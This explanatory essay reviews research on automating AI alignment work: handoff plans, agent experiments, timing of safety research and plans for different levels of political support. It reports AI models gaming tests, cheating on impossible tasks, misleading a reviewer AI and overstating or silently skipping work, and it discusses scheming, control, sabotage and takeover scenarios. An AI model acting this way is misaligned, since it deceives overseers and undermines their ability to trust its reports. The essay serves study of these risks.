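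An original idea can still be empirical in this sense. Einstein's theory of relativity changed the basic concepts of physics, but it also made predictions that physicists could test.

Carlsmith thinks people have a decent record of judging research in fields like biology and physics, and a worse record in philosophy and futurism. Much alignment research resembles biology or physics in this respect. AI companies also want AI that does good science, so they have a commercial reason to learn how to judge its scientific work. He therefore expects AI that isn't scheming to become useful for empirical alignment research at about the same time as it becomes useful for other sciences.

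Carlsmith proposes to automate the empirical work first and use the results to make AI's conceptual work safer. AI could run many experiments on how to detect scheming, how to help people judge difficult answers, and how far good behaviour on easy tasks carries over to hard ones. Developers would then know more about when to trust an AI on questions that only argument can settle. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

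One critic objected that ordinary experiments already depend on conceptual thinking. The critic had found two figures for how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating the experiments would probably confirm both. According to the critic, one team had measured how fast the chemical leaves the gap between nerve cells and assumed that this was the reabsorption time. Alignment researchers could make a similar mistake by trying to measure honesty but actually measuring how well a model recognises a test.

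Carlsmith answered that biologists could test this explanation once somebody had suggested it. That still requires somebody to suggest it. The critic noted that people can usually check an AI's claim that a paper is missing something, but they can't check its claim that nothing is missing. Experiments help people refute claims, but they help much less in finding a consideration that nobody has raised.

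Mistakes in AI development are also easier to recover from than mistakes in alignment. A company that trains a worse model sees the effect in its revenue and can try again, but it may not get another try if it misjudges whether a powerful AI is aligned. Carlsmith accepts that capability research may be easier to automate, and he considers restraint in building more capable AI extremely important even if people manage to automate alignment research.

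### From faster research to handoff

When people use AI only to speed up research, they still decide what the results mean, so the work can't go much faster than they can understand it. Handing the research over to AI removes that limit, but it also removes the human check on the results.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues, all at UK AISI, describe how a developer could gradually move from using AI to speed up research to handing the research over to it. At an early stage, they expect agents to improve models on chosen safety measures, build tests and monitor other models' output, while people set the targets and put the evidence together. Later, agents would invent the measures themselves and write an increasing share of the safety assessment, leaving people in the position of a funder reading reports from its projects.

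People leave some judgement to AI even at the early stage. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret ambiguous responses. Someone who reads only the final report leaves all those choices to the AI, even though the task looks like routine engineering.

### How well-meaning AI could mislead a developer

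Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan with three steps:

1. A developer builds agents that can do empirical alignment work and confirms that they are not scheming.
2. People and agents together build the case that the next generation of agents is safe, and the agents do a larger share of the work each time.
3. People hand over the main responsibility for research once agents outperform them at every relevant task.

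The work on each generation ends in an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of how likely the next generation is to be free of scheming. The developer uses this estimate to decide whether to deploy. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agents are not scheming. They set aside the case where nobody finds a way to align the next generation, since the developer would then know it had failed. They worry about a developer that fails but thinks it has succeeded.

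They think this could happen because alignment research is full of *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, meaning tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people systematically misjudge. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Nobody can fully specify what a bus looks like, for example, but people reliably recognise one in a photograph. People can't reliably judge what an honesty test on today's model implies about a more capable model with real power. They also can't test this safely by giving the new model that power, so they have to rely on substitutes such as tests on weaker models.

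Combining the evidence is another such task, because separate studies can share a mistake. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its next AI is scheming. Researchers then run ten studies and find no signs of scheming. Each study would find nothing if the AI weren't scheming, and would miss a schemer half the time. If the studies are independent, all ten would miss a schemer only once in 1,024 times, so the chance that the AI is scheming falls to about one in 4,000.

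Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same theory of how AI behaves. If there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong, and a wrong theory would lead the studies to clear any AI, all ten would clear a schemer about 20% of the time. After all ten clear an AI, the chance that it is scheming is still about 5%, 200 times the first estimate, even though nobody made a mistake in any single experiment. Ninety more studies based on the same theory would hardly change the figure. The numbers are invented, but the same problem could make a large volume of AI research reassure people more than it should.

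Human researchers make errors of judgement too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. Most sciences can tolerate such mistakes because later work corrects them. In alignment research, the correction might come only after a developer had deployed a misaligned AI.

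Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI's errors to be harder to find than human ones. Training that rewards human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Copies of one model share the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. AI can also produce more papers than people have time to read, and some of its arguments may be too hard for people to understand. These are good reasons for concern. Bowkis and colleagues also say that AI will make mistakes no person would make, but this is a less convincing reason to expect hidden errors. In their example, an agent gives a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer might miss that once, but could easily check for it afterwards.

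They cite companies' own tests as evidence that current models already misreport difficult work. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, the model tried to cheat 45% of the time by default. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible task in 29% of samples. Because the companies caught this behaviour, the figures are evidence that models are prone to it, but not that people would miss it in harder work.

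### Possible remedies

Asking people to reward better research doesn't solve the problem if they can't tell which research is better. Bowkis and colleagues consider two alternatives.

One approach is to rely, as Clymer does, on skills carrying over from tasks that people can check. For example, a developer could train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it would also become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the model may learn only their flaws. To know whether the skill has carried over, the developer would also need either better ways to judge the harder task directly or a theory of how AI generalises that is good enough to predict the result.

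*Scalable oversight* is a family of methods that aim to improve people's judgement so they can supervise work they couldn't evaluate unaided. Many of these methods break a hard question into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles. First, some of the smaller questions will still need judgement, such as how far results from a deliberately flawed model apply to a real one. Second, existing methods have no good way to combine answers that share assumptions. Asking an AI to choose the few studies that matter most would make this easier, but people would then have to trust its choice.

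Most of the proposed research uses questions with known answers. Researchers could give non-experts a problem that experts can judge, and see whether an oversight method brings the non-experts' judgments closer to the experts'. They could also ask agents to continue a real research project whose results came out after the agents' training, then compare the agents' decisions with what people did and found. Other proposals are to test how well AI combines related forecasts, and to hide errors in a collection of papers to see which kinds of review catch them.

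*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* contains no new experiments and doesn't estimate how often a safety assessment would mislead a developer. But it weakens one part of Carlsmith's plan, because a developer can learn about the next AI from experiments done by AI only after somebody has judged how relevant those experiments are. Some conceptual work therefore has to come before the empirical work is useful. The paper and Carlsmith still recommend much the same research next, on when good performance on checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones.

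### An experiment with ten known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) details the experiment in which AI systems devised ways to reduce ten alignment failures. The ten include deception, flattery, power seeking, answering disguised harmful requests, and making claims that a source doesn't support. Because all ten have public tests, reducing them was a number-go-up task.

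Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour, and saw the score before trying again. The agents shared their results and could continue for up to 48 hours. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions. The team also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

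For each failure, the agents tried to improve three to five tests at once. On each test, the team measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions. With two tests, a method that closed 40% of one gap and 10% of the other would score √(0.4 × 0.1) = 20%. A method that closed none of the gap on one test would score zero, however well it did on the rest. This stopped the agents from specialising in the easiest test, which seems to have mattered, because when the team gave agents only one test to improve, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

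On all ten failures, the agents' highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected for further study also helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When an automated auditing tool called Petri tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation, these methods reduced it in almost every comparison. The agents had not trained against Petri in this part of the study, so the Petri results are the best evidence that the improvements were real.

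For comparison, 28 researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented and tested. On all seven failures, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so.

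Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the researchers never saw a result and so could not improve their ideas. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better with more time and stronger incentives. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. If 150 equally good methods had scores that differed only by random noise, the best score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. The best of four scores, roughly the number of human ideas for each failure, would be about one standard deviation too high.

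They think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. The agents didn't need people to supply starting ideas, since they did about as well in 30 runs that started from one of the researchers' ideas as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

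People still had to supply the failures and the tests. Chen and colleagues point out that some dangerous failures may be new, or too rare in today's models for anyone to have written a test, so agents would have no score to improve. They suggest training a model on the history of earlier generations to predict which new failures the next generation will have. Those predictions would be difficult to make, but people could score them once the next generation existed.

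The agents also tended to propose similar approaches. On flattery, 98% of their proposals used the same basic approach, and on power seeking 95% did. This similarity is harmless when an independent test decides which method works, but it would matter much more if a developer counted the agents' agreement as evidence, as Bowkis and colleagues fear.

After the runs, another AI checked 1,601 attempts and identified cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent had rerun a method it had already tried, to get a higher score by chance. Other agents had imitated a test's format in their training data or tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their plans. The team excluded all 39 attempts, only one of which had ranked near the top. But Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence about a scheming AI.

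An early follow-up was closer to the plan of using one generation of models to align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 devised training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, aiming to reduce all ten failures together. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, the model's alignment score on Petri reached 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is weaker evidence than the main experiment because Sonnet was training the model against Petri itself. The unfinished model had also already received some alignment training, and the score covers only the ten failures.

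### Two questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on work closer to normal science. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 to spend on model use and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote those two papers then graded the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

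The question closer to alignment is how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well developers can control them. The other is how a model that works with tables of data could detect that new data differ from what it expects.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faults in rented computers. Their literature reviews impressed the original authors, who also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable. But both authors clearly rejected the papers. On a six-point scale, the persona paper received a 2 and the other a 1.

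The main problem was judgement. The agents dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments and never went back to them. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried several ways to detect changed data, failed, and concluded that its model's internal signals offered no advantage for the task. The author who graded that paper called the step from a few failures to a general conclusion "a huge leap". A safety researcher who looked for scheming in six ways, found nothing and declared the AI safe would be making the same mistake.

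Both agents had also asked other AIs to review their drafts, and these reviews raised many of the points that the human experts later made. The agents needed to rethink their studies, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues think AI may be better at judging research than at producing it, which would help people use AI to check research done by AI. But both papers were bad, so the reviews don't show that AI reviewers can do better than rejecting every paper.

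The agents did not fake their results, and they abandoned attractive initial claims when the evidence contradicted them. Assistant agents misreported results five times, and the lead agent caught it each time, as its instructions required. So research can be honest and still be of little use, as Wentworth expects alignment research by AI to be.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written both. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. They repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software to see whether the choice of model or software explained the failures. Most of the same problems appeared. Stronger models may do better, and the team plans to test some.

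The graders had already spent months on the same questions, and a thorough review still took them days. If agents were producing thousands of papers, people could rarely give AI-written safety research that much attention, and for many questions no human would have worked out the answer first.

### How models describe their own work

People who can't check everything have to rely partly on an AI's own account of what it did. Ryan Greenblatt criticizes such accounts in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 and based mostly on his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

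He found that the models often overstated what they had done, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks whose results software can't easily check. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published study and test some variations, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so. Opus 4.6 sometimes cheated on very hard tasks without a clear test, and on some types of task it cheated well over half the time.

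In one case, Greenblatt had several agents work separately on raising a score and asked another AI to combine their methods. One method was blatant cheating. The AI that combined them had identified the cheating and told him as soon as he asked, but it hadn't drawn his attention to it, so he wasted time improving a worthless result.

He suspects that training has rewarded the models for looking successful on tasks where human or automated graders can't tell whether they succeeded. He doesn't think the models are scheming. In his experience, they are improving faster at making hard-to-check work look good than at doing it, and they hardly seem to try on conceptual and writing tasks.

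A second AI reviewing the work helps, but a confident write-up can easily mislead it. Greenblatt designed reviews for the specific problems he had noticed, and these solved one problem about 80% of the way and a related one about 50%. He says designing them took human judgement. Reviewers also became less reliable when the agents had already used similar reviews to guide their work.

These are one experienced user's impressions, and he warns that he gives models harder tasks than most people do and leaves them to work alone for longer. But others describe similar experiences in the discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. One participant quotes Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who wrote a paper with Claude and found that it had adjusted parameters to make its graphs match. It had also dropped a source of uncertainty from a graph and then smoothed the curve. Schwartz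 decided he had to check every step himself, which he could do because he knew the subject.

An employee of an AI company replied to Greenblatt that current models are "pretty aligned" in more important ways. The employee didn't dispute his observations but thought he should have said how much worse things could be, since current models don't scheme and generally admit their mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agreed with much of this, including that models generally admit mistakes, but he was less sure that no model deliberately tries to please the grader during training.

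Another commenter noted that Anthropic claimed improvements on many of these behaviours when it released Opus 4.7 soon afterwards. Greenblatt had expected such progress. For tasks as hard to check as the ones he was using at the time, he gave a 70% chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. He thinks similar problems are very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is barely easier than doing the work, because commercial pressure mostly improves what customers can notice.

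So the employee's reply is reassuring about scheming but less so about research. A model that admits a shortcut when asked is much easier to supervise than one that lies, but the person still has to know what to ask. The model's honesty also doesn't help at all with mistakes it hasn't noticed. One participant suggested that such mistakes could be the more serious danger, because users complain when an AI cheats but may never notice when it is sincerely wrong.

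Hard-to-check work often becomes easier to check with time. For example, the predictions in a strategy memo might come true or fail within six months. In alignment research, developers could ask an AI to predict how well a safety method will work on the next model, then score the prediction once that model exists. These scores would build up a record of the AI's judgement. The record would be least informative about the first model able to take over, since no earlier model would have been in that position.

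### How far the evidence reaches

The studies cover the parts of alignment research that people can check most easily.

| Research task | Where it was tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing a known failure that has good tests | Chen and colleagues, ten failures | AI does well, and independent tests confirm it |
| Engineering and running experiments | Chen and colleagues; Kirgis and colleagues | AI needs little help |
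| Designing a study and drawing conclusions | Kirgis and colleagues, two questions, one close to alignment | Poor, and experts could tell |
| Reporting difficult work accurately | Redwood Research, one user's experience | Unreliable unless someone asks the right question |
| Judging whether a fix will work on a far more capable AI | Not tested in these studies | Unknown |
| Combining many results into a safety assessment | Not tested in these studies | Unknown |
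| Answering conceptual questions about alignment | Redwood Research, impressions only | Apparently little effort from the AI |

The evidence here therefore supports Carlsmith's first step, automating empirical research, for problems that people already know how to measure. It gives much less support for automating open-ended experiments, and it does not test his second step, using the results to make conceptual work safer.

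None of these studies measured how often people accept bad alignment research by AI. Chen and colleagues used automatic tests to judge the methods, and Kirgis and colleagues' experts saw only two papers, both poor. To measure this, researchers would have to give reviewers a mixture of sound and flawed work, under realistic time pressure, on questions whose answers only the organisers know. They could do that with today's models.

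## Which work must be done now and which can wait

Researchers can start some projects with today's models, but they might finish others much faster once AI can help. Greenblatt expects this speedup for most problems beyond the early stage, and he argues in *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?* that today's researchers would struggle to compete with future ones on those problems.

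### Competing with future researchers

One reader replied that future researchers will have only the tools that today's researchers build for them, so the aim should be to equip them. The reader argued that if James Watt and his peers had lived a century later, people would have started work on steam engines later, and the engines at any given date would have been no better than they actually were.

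Greenblatt said he had meant much the same, since he wants today's researchers to make early AI safe and productive for their successors. But he would leave many general research tools to others, who will build them anyway.

The reader also wanted to leave future researchers a collection of ideas, including ones that had failed and ones that nobody could investigate properly yet. The reader saw no reason to argue against any safe line of research unless resources are scarce. Greenblatt answered that they are scarce, and that many good directions go unexplored because there are better ones. He concluded that a line of research has to be better than the alternatives, although he thinks the field should often diversify.

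The comparison with Watt works best for research that AI could not quickly repeat. Nobody could have made up a century's delay to the steam engine. But if AI could redo two years of failed experiments in a week, a record of those failures would save only a week. Researchers could still use the record to test an AI, because they would know why each idea failed and could check whether the AI noticed the flaw.

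### Ord's theory of timing

The philosopher Toby Ord gave a general account of this choice in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He starts from the fact that the distant future is hard to predict. Someone who spends ten years working on a distant danger may find that a different danger was more serious, that other people would have done the work anyway, or that later tools make the work easy. Other things being equal, an hour of work is therefore worth more the closer it is in time to the danger.

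Ord gives four reasons why earlier work can still be worth more:

- *Course setting* means finding out whether a field is working on the wrong thing. The sooner people change direction, the less effort they waste.
- *Self-improvement* means gaining lasting skills or influence, which people can use for longer if they have them sooner.
- *Growth* means increasing the amount of work that people can do later. Ord thinks an hour spent recruiting people to a cause could produce a hundred hours of later work, though a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.
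- *Serial depth* means that some work consists of steps that people have to do in order. Adding more people at the end can't make up for a late start.

He thinks it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. He makes exceptions for early research that shows whether a danger is real, gives the field academic credibility or helps it raise money. He is least sure about serial depth, because the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most.

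When Ord wrote this, the median expert in a recent survey gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, so he was planning for a delay of about 25 years. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), his median for transformative AI is 2038, about 12 years away, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

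A shorter delay weakens both parts of Ord's earlier argument. Researchers can see the problem more clearly, so specific research is less likely to miss it, and growth has less time to produce results. Ord adds that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work now more valuable.

He still thinks the safety community may be neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a five-year project would keep about 80% of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI's arrival and the current neglect of long projects.

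Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) reaches a conclusion close to Greenblatt's. Only people alive before the first major AI transformation can prepare for it, while later people can work on later ones. By then, more people will be paying attention, and a huge amount of AI labour may far outweigh today's research on the same questions. Forethought accepts that some later problems need an early start, most clearly because of serial depth.

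### A worked example

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay that disputes MIRI's pessimism, describes a scenario in which 10,000 copies of the best and most trustworthy researchers run at ten times human speed. These copies could do far more research in a few months than the whole field has done so far.

Suppose 500 people work for two years before AI can replace researchers. They do 1,000 researcher-years of work. If 10,000 AI researchers then work at ten times human speed for three months, they do 10,000 × 10 × 0.25 = 25,000 researcher-years.

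If the people spend their two years on work that the AIs would otherwise do, they add 1,000 researcher-years, or 4%. If they instead find a way to make the AIs 10% more productive, they add 2,500. On these numbers, today's researchers should help the AIs work better and leave most of the problems to them.

But the 10% improvement beats 1,000 researcher-years of direct work only if the AIs do more than 10,000 researcher-years of useful work, and there are several reasons they might do much less.

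The first is limited computing power. The AIs supply 200 times as much labour as the 500 people. If both groups have the same computers for their experiments, and output grows with the square root of labour, the AIs produce results only about 14 times as fast. They have an eighth as much time, so they finish about 1.8 times as much research as the people did. A company will probably have more computing power by then, but it would need far more to restore the original result.

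Some research also has to happen in sequence. Working at ten times human speed, AIs could do two and a half years of consecutive work in three months, however many copies are running. They could not finish a project that needs four years of consecutive work in that time, but they could if people had already done the first two years. The essay accepts that this limit might be serious, and suggests that AIs could help arrange a short pause to gain time.

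Finally, the AIs may have poor judgement, so people would have to check their work. In three months, 500 people can do 125 researcher-years of checking. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the research, they can check 1,250 researcher-years of the AIs' work and will have to ignore the other 95% or trust it unchecked.

| Assumption | Usable AI research, in researcher-years | Gain from 1,000 researcher-years of direct early work | Gain from making AIs 10% more productive |
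|---|---|---|---|
| All AI labour is useful | 25,000 | 4% | 10% |
| Output grows with the square root of labour | About 1,770 | About 57% | 10% |
| People must check everything | 1,250 | 80% | None |

In the last case, early research that made checking twice as fast would add 1,250 researcher-years, more than the direct work would. The best preparation therefore depends on what will limit the AIs. If the limit is judgement, researchers should now develop better ways to check AI's work and improve its reasoning. If the limit is the number of steps that must be done in order, they should start the longest projects now. Experiments can usually wait if AIs could run them in parallel and the results are easy to check.

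A commenter on the essay doubted that people could oversee alignment research done by AI, because they would have to tell whether a change improved the AI or helped it evade further oversight. Someone replied that people only have to align the first such AI, which doesn't need to do much more work than they can evaluate. This makes early work on checking more important, because every later generation would depend on the first.

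AI labour will also be limited at the start of the early stage. The *AI 2040* roadmap estimates that safety research will go only about three times as fast, on average, while the speed-up of AI R&D labour rises from 3 to 15 times. At that rate, 500 people would do 1,500 researcher-years of work in a year, and 1,000 researcher-years done in advance would add two thirds to that total. Researchers therefore can't postpone everything, because they will need some of the results before AI can help much.

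### Priorities in four phases

Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap divides the work into four phases. They recommend it to a responsible company with a short lead, but they don't predict that any company will follow it.

| Phase | When it takes place | Main priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | From now until initial transformative AI | Develop methods for control, for avoiding scheming and for testing AI |
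| Mitigation and elicitation | From then until the company pauses | Prevent catastrophe, get good safety work from AI and gain time |
| Pause | By default, from the minimum capability for handoff until handoff | Make AI trustworthy and competent enough to take over |
| After handoff | From handoff onwards | AI runs the research, builds its successors and deals with rivals |

During preparation, AI is too weak to be a major direct threat to humanity's survival and can't yet transform safety research. The roadmap relies mostly on methods that researchers can improve by experiment. Researchers would evaluate control measures, study AI systems that scheme or resemble schemers, and test how AI behaves when it isn't trying to deceive them. Greenblatt and Larsen think building good tests could account for most of the difficulty of each method. This is a strong reason to start building them now,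 even though researchers will have to adapt them to later systems.

Some of this research depends on systems that don't exist yet. The roadmap's low-confidence guess is that half the value of studying scheming comes from AIs that become schemers without being trained to, a third from more abstract comparisons, and a sixth from AIs trained to act like schemers. Researchers can do the last two kinds of work today, but they may need more capable AI before they can learn much from studying schemers that weren't trained to scheme.

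If the experimental methods fail or improve too slowly, researchers will need approaches they have good theoretical reasons to trust. The most promising one in the roadmap is to keep the AI's important reasoning readable, so that it can't scheme undetected. It would be risky to leave all such work until the experiments have failed, because a long theoretical project could have too many consecutive steps to finish in the remaining time.

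In the second phase, Greenblatt and Larsen consider it most important to stop AIs from secretly giving their successors harmful aims. Their next priorities are to stop AIs from sabotaging safety research and from gaining political influence within the company. They rank escape lower because most of the computing power would still be inside the company.

The company would use AI mainly for safety research, and increasingly to prepare for handoff. It would also use AI to gain time, for instance by developing technology to verify international agreements or showing governments how serious the dangers are. Some of these projects may need AI much more capable than what is available when the second phase begins.

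If a company catches an AI scheming, it should reconsider how it uses its AI, tell the public and keep records that outsiders can verify. Greenblatt and Larsen hope such evidence would persuade governments to cooperate. They also think the company should prepare for governments not acting even if it keeps catching misaligned AI.

### When to pause

Under the roadmap's default plan, the company would stop making its AI more capable once the AI reaches the minimum level for handoff. The company would then spend most of its lead time making the handoff to that AI safe, and leave the rest for the AI to use afterwards. Pausing later is more productive than pausing earlier because AI can speed up the research more by then, and researchers can study the system they may have to trust.

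Suppose a company can pause for four months. If AI triples the pace of safety research at an early stage, pausing then gives the company a year's worth of research. If AI later speeds it up tenfold, waiting to pause until then gives the company more than three years' worth. The extra two years are worth waiting for only if the company can get its AI to that level without a catastrophe.

Greenblatt and Larsen would consider slowing down earlier in three situations:

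- Control may stop working before AI can take over the research. They would still accept some extra danger at this point to save time for the handoff.
- The company may have such a large lead that it can pause early and still have enough time later. They think this is unlikely.
- Rivals may depend on stealing its models and methods. Slowing down would then cost little, because it would slow the rivals too.

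They would continue past the default level if safety research needed smarter AI and control still worked. But they usually expect the limit to be people's ability to understand the results, in which case smarter AI wouldn't help much. They might also continue if they were very confident in a method for preventing scheming, or if a project other than handoff needed more capable AI. In a desperate case, the safety team may have no say because its company is scaling regardless.

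The roadmap also considers giving up control measures early and spending the effort on handoff instead. The company would be gambling that its AIs were not scheming. This could make sense if the risk of scheming were low, or if the company had too little time to prepare a handoff any other way. Control may therefore not be the right investment at every point in the early stage, even for people who generally favour it.

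A company could also stop scaling and give its safety research to the rivals that overtake it. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that a chief executive would allow this. Stopping would free all the company's resources for safety and show that its concern was sincere, but it would help with the later danger only if a rival used the research.

After the handoff to AIs that can replace researchers, people inside the company no longer need an overall strategy. Besides sharing safety methods and arguing for regulation, the AIs might stay ahead of rivals or sabotage them. Today's researchers can leave most of the detailed planning for this phase to the AIs, which will know much more about their own situation.

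### Five plans for different amounts of support

How much work can wait also depends on how long developers will have. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025), Greenblatt describes plans for situations with progressively less political support for safety, including a Plan E for when there is almost none.

| Plan | Support and lead time | Recommended work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation; 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and develop AI slowly under control |
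| B | The American government secures 1–3 years | Concentrate on safety during that time |
| C | A leading company uses its lead of 2–9 months | Work on misalignment and make a quick handoff, which may be rough |
| D | A small team inside a company has limited computing power and little backing | Get safety research from AI and prepare a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost nobody makes a serious effort | Build political will |

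He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Weighing how likely and how dangerous each situation is, he recommends that people focus on Plans C and D. He thinks the staff and leaders of AI companies will be especially important in both.

The safest plan does not necessarily deserve the most technical work. In an invented example where Plan A has a 10% chance of happening, eliminating its entire 7% risk would lower the overall risk by 0.7 percentage points. If Plan D has a 40% chance, better preparation that lowers its risk by only five points would lower the overall risk by two points.

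Making a better plan more likely could reduce risk even more. Moving three percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower overall risk by 0.03 × 68 = 2.04 points, about as much as the improvement to Plan D. Greenblatt's recommendation is therefore most convincing for people who can do technical work or influence a company. Someone with a real chance of bringing about international cooperation might do more good by working on that.

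The plans also differ in how much research can wait. Suppose AI help lets 500 researchers work three times as fast. During the ten years of Plan A, they would do 15,000 researcher-years of work, so 1,000 done in advance would add about 7%. In the six months of lead time under Plan C, they would do only 750, less than the 1,000 done in advance. Under Plan D, a team of 20 working at the same speed would do 30 researcher-years in six months, and would depend almost entirely on what other people had already prepared.

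This makes preparing for Plans C and D more urgent than preparing for Plan A. A method that needs hundreds of specialists or most of a company's computers would be useless to Plan D's small team, so researchers working on that plan should produce tested methods that need few people, use little computing power, and are easy to adapt.

Under Plan A, by contrast, researchers could leave many technical questions until they had better systems to study. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* depicts such a case, with superintelligence delayed by ten years. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, describe the decade as a cautious period for solving alignment, spreading AI's power widely and keeping the process reversible. The urgent work for this plan is political, because the delay will happen only if governments agree to it.

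Some alternatives to handoff also depend on how much time is available. The *AI 2040* roadmap includes a very low-confidence guess that an enormous effort could produce computer emulations of human brains within three to five years of having quite powerful AI. That fits within Plan A but looks almost hopeless under Plan C.

Preparation doesn't make a short lead safe. Greenblatt and Larsen say that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows their roadmap for Plan C.

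### Whether to improve AI's conceptual reasoning early

Early work on AI's conceptual reasoning could greatly improve the quality of later research, but it could also make AI more dangerous sooner. Greenblatt and Larsen consider conceptual reasoning the most likely bottleneck for handoff. They would train and test AI on difficult problems in fields such as physics and economics, hoping the skill carries over to safety research. They acknowledge that this is capabilities research and could speed up AI development, so they would pursue it only with care.

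In a 2026 discussion of their argument, one analyst imagined a responsible company whose rival is three months from AI that can rapidly improve itself. The analyst supposed that the company needs 25 to 125 years of intellectual progress to deal with the danger, so it would have to work 100 to 500 times as fast as people do.

In theory, AIs could do it. They might think 50 times as fast as people, their numbers might multiply the pace of work by another 10 to 20, and working around the clock might triple it again. Together, these would speed up the work at least 1,500 times. But if people had to check everything, the analyst thought the speed-up might be tenfold rather than hundredfold. That would give the company two and a half years of progress in three months.

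The company would then have to hand the work over to AIs. If their conceptual reasoning was noticeably worse than people's, they would take the research in the wrong direction, because this kind of work is hard to break into small tasks. Scaling up the AI until its reasoning was good enough would also raise the risk of scheming. If safety researchers improved conceptual reasoning in particular, the company could hand the work to an AI that was less capable overall and have more time to test it.

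The main objection is that better reasoning may also make an AI a better schemer. The analyst expected only part of the improvement to carry over to scheming, because a schemer also has to think and act without leaving traces. Another participant described an AI whose aims conflict with people's but which is too incoherent or short-sighted to realise it. Better reasoning could lead that AI to notice the conflict and start scheming.

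The plan also depends on the company using the improvement to hand off earlier. If the company keeps scaling until a fixed date, it will end up with an equally large AI that is better at reasoning about how to deceive people. If it never hands off, human checking will still limit the work, and the improvement will mainly add danger. The analyst also worried that better strategic reasoning could help a company's leaders or a government seize power, since they could remove the safeguards themselves.

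Suppose a large AI has a 20% chance of being a schemer, a smaller one has a 12% chance, and better conceptual reasoning adds three percentage points to either. With the improvement, the chance falls from 20% to 15% if a company switches to the smaller AI, but rises to 23% if it keeps the larger one. On these invented numbers, the improvement lowers the expected chance of scheming only if the company is more than 37.5% likely to switch. It could still be worthwhile below that figure if the AI did much better work on other dangers.

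One participant suggested improving AI's conceptual reasoning soon, while people can still read much of that reasoning and AI is too weak to scheme successfully. The participant also thought an AI with better judgement might recommend slowing down and coordinating to everyone who asked its advice. But the participant was torn, because the work could also bring forward AI that can take over, and could lead AI agents to discover that their aims differ from people's.

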